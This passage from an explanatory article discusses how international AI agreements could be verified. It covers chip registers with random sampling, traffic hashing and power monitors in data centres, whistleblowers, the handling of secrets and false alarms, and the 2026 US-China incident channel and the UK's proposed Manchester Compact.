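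A register would be much less complete for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. In theory, that is enough to hide a cluster the size of Colossus 2, which had roughly 770,000 chips in July 2026. Even if the owner of the chips is known, their location might not be.

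Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips throughout their lives. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips has disappeared, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the problem is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of chips were missing, 300 checks would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. But 1% of a fleet of 4 million is 40,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week if they were H100s. Detecting a loss of 1,000 chips with the same confidence would take about 12,000 checks. That number is still manageable when thousands of chips are in one building, provided each chip has an identity that the owner can't copy onto a fake.

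The register would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible today. But a state could more easily understate the output of a known factory, so inspectors would need access to production lines as well as warehouses.

### Instruments inside declared data centres

At a declared site, inspectors would have to check that the chips did the work the operator reported and nothing else important. One method is to monitor the traffic between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a monitor that stores a timestamped hash of everything that passes through it. A hash is a short string calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

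Combined with other proposals, a check could work like this:

1. The operator keeps the original data and declares what the chips computed.
2. The inspectors choose a random part of that work.
3. The operator supplies the relevant code and data to a secure data centre that both sides have examined.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the stored hashes, repeat the work and compare the results.
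5. Only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a neutral data centre of this kind, which the parties would build and secure together. The main attraction is that a company could show what it had done without handing its model to a rival. But an operator might invent a record that passes the check, and Baker and colleagues say countering this requires further tests. The traffic monitor also provides no information about undeclared sites, which its designers leave outside the scope of their work.

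As a second check, inspectors could calculate how much power the declared work should have used and compare it with power meter readings to look for an excess. Simulations and small laboratory experiments suggest that power measurements can also distinguish training from other uses, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this across a whole large data centre with an uncooperative operator. A 5% error at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them, enough to reach the lowest limit in about six days. Reducing the error might require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total.

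The chips could also report their own activity, which would give the most direct view of their work, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' security. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. If existing chips were not secure enough, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate instruments avoid some of these problems because their designers can keep them simple and let both sides take samples apart.

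Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about security features already in some leading chips. They think rules on computation in data centres are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort, and that separate instruments might be ready after several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues also think reliable verification is achievable, but warn that companies have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. These are judgements about designs, so the five-year estimate deserves caution until a skilled team has tried to cheat in a trial.

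Insiders could provide evidence sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could meet staff regularly in private, which would make it harder for an employer to silence staff. The host would have to permit these meetings, and a government could still restrict a secret project to a few people it trusts. Insiders will also become a weaker source of evidence as AI takes over more of AI development.

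### Consent, secrets and doubtful cases

A meter inside a data centre depends on its host's cooperation much more than a seismic station does, because no instrument abroad can replace it if the host switches it off. The agreement could treat an unexplained gap in the meter's data as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for a refusal to cooperate. That would discourage interruptions, but inspectors still wouldn't know what the chips had done during the gap.

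Secrecy is another difficulty. Seismic records reveal little about a bomb's design, so every member of the test-ban organisation can have the raw data. Records from inside a data centre, however, might expose a company's model, its customers or military work, so states would probably have to share only the results of agreed tests. They would also want assurance that the instruments were not being used to spy on them. Baker and colleagues suggest building devices to identical, openly published designs and having both sides scan them and dismantle a random sample. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

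This would leave smaller countries with less evidence to examine themselves than they have under the test ban. They could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have a strong reason to report the other's violations. That would work less well if both wanted to hide something, or if an accusation rested on classified evidence, as with the American claims about Chinese nuclear testing.

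The network would also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged only 1% of sites each day, a network covering 1,000 sites would raise ten false alarms a day. Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response in which inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. States would have to agree in advance who could order each step. They would also have to bring the agreement into force before inspections could begin, which they have not done for the nuclear test ban.

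Governments may never accept any of these proposals. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computation will remain largely unverifiable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperation. It also notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong protection of its models. But that strategy would do little to reassure other countries about what the United States was building.

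Supporters reply that better verification can make agreements politically possible. Nuclear history gives this some support, since the Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested a seismic network for years before states negotiated the test ban. Similar work on AI has only begun, and neither of the following examples is a worldwide trial with working instruments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers to compare possible methods, and says that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also produced a brief on verifying claims about how developers train and test advanced AI.

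### The US-China dialogue and the Manchester Compact

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week the two countries agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next high-level exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

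The announced terms do not appear to define banned training or provide for a chip register, meters or inspections. The channel could still be useful for requesting an explanation when something looks suspicious. But it depends on one side deciding to tell the other about an incident, whereas a monitoring network collects evidence whether or not a government wants to report it.

Leaving out export controls probably made agreement easier. It also avoided a problem that any chip register would face. A complete list of China's chips might include some that companies had obtained in breach of American rules, and China would be unlikely to declare them without a promise that the United States wouldn't use the list to tighten those rules.

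In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This promise is especially hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of effort, because inspectors would need access to mobile, secret equipment.

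Britain is preparing a broader proposal for its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its central principle is permanent human control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

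Independent checks are the closest of these to verification. They could give outside specialists access to a model or its test results, but they would apply to systems that a developer had disclosed. The published outline does not appear to include a method for finding undeclared data centres or a threshold that a monitor could measure. Britain could try to add such terms during the negotiations. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the effort needs the United States and China. A monitoring network would need them too, because they are the two countries most likely to suspect each other.
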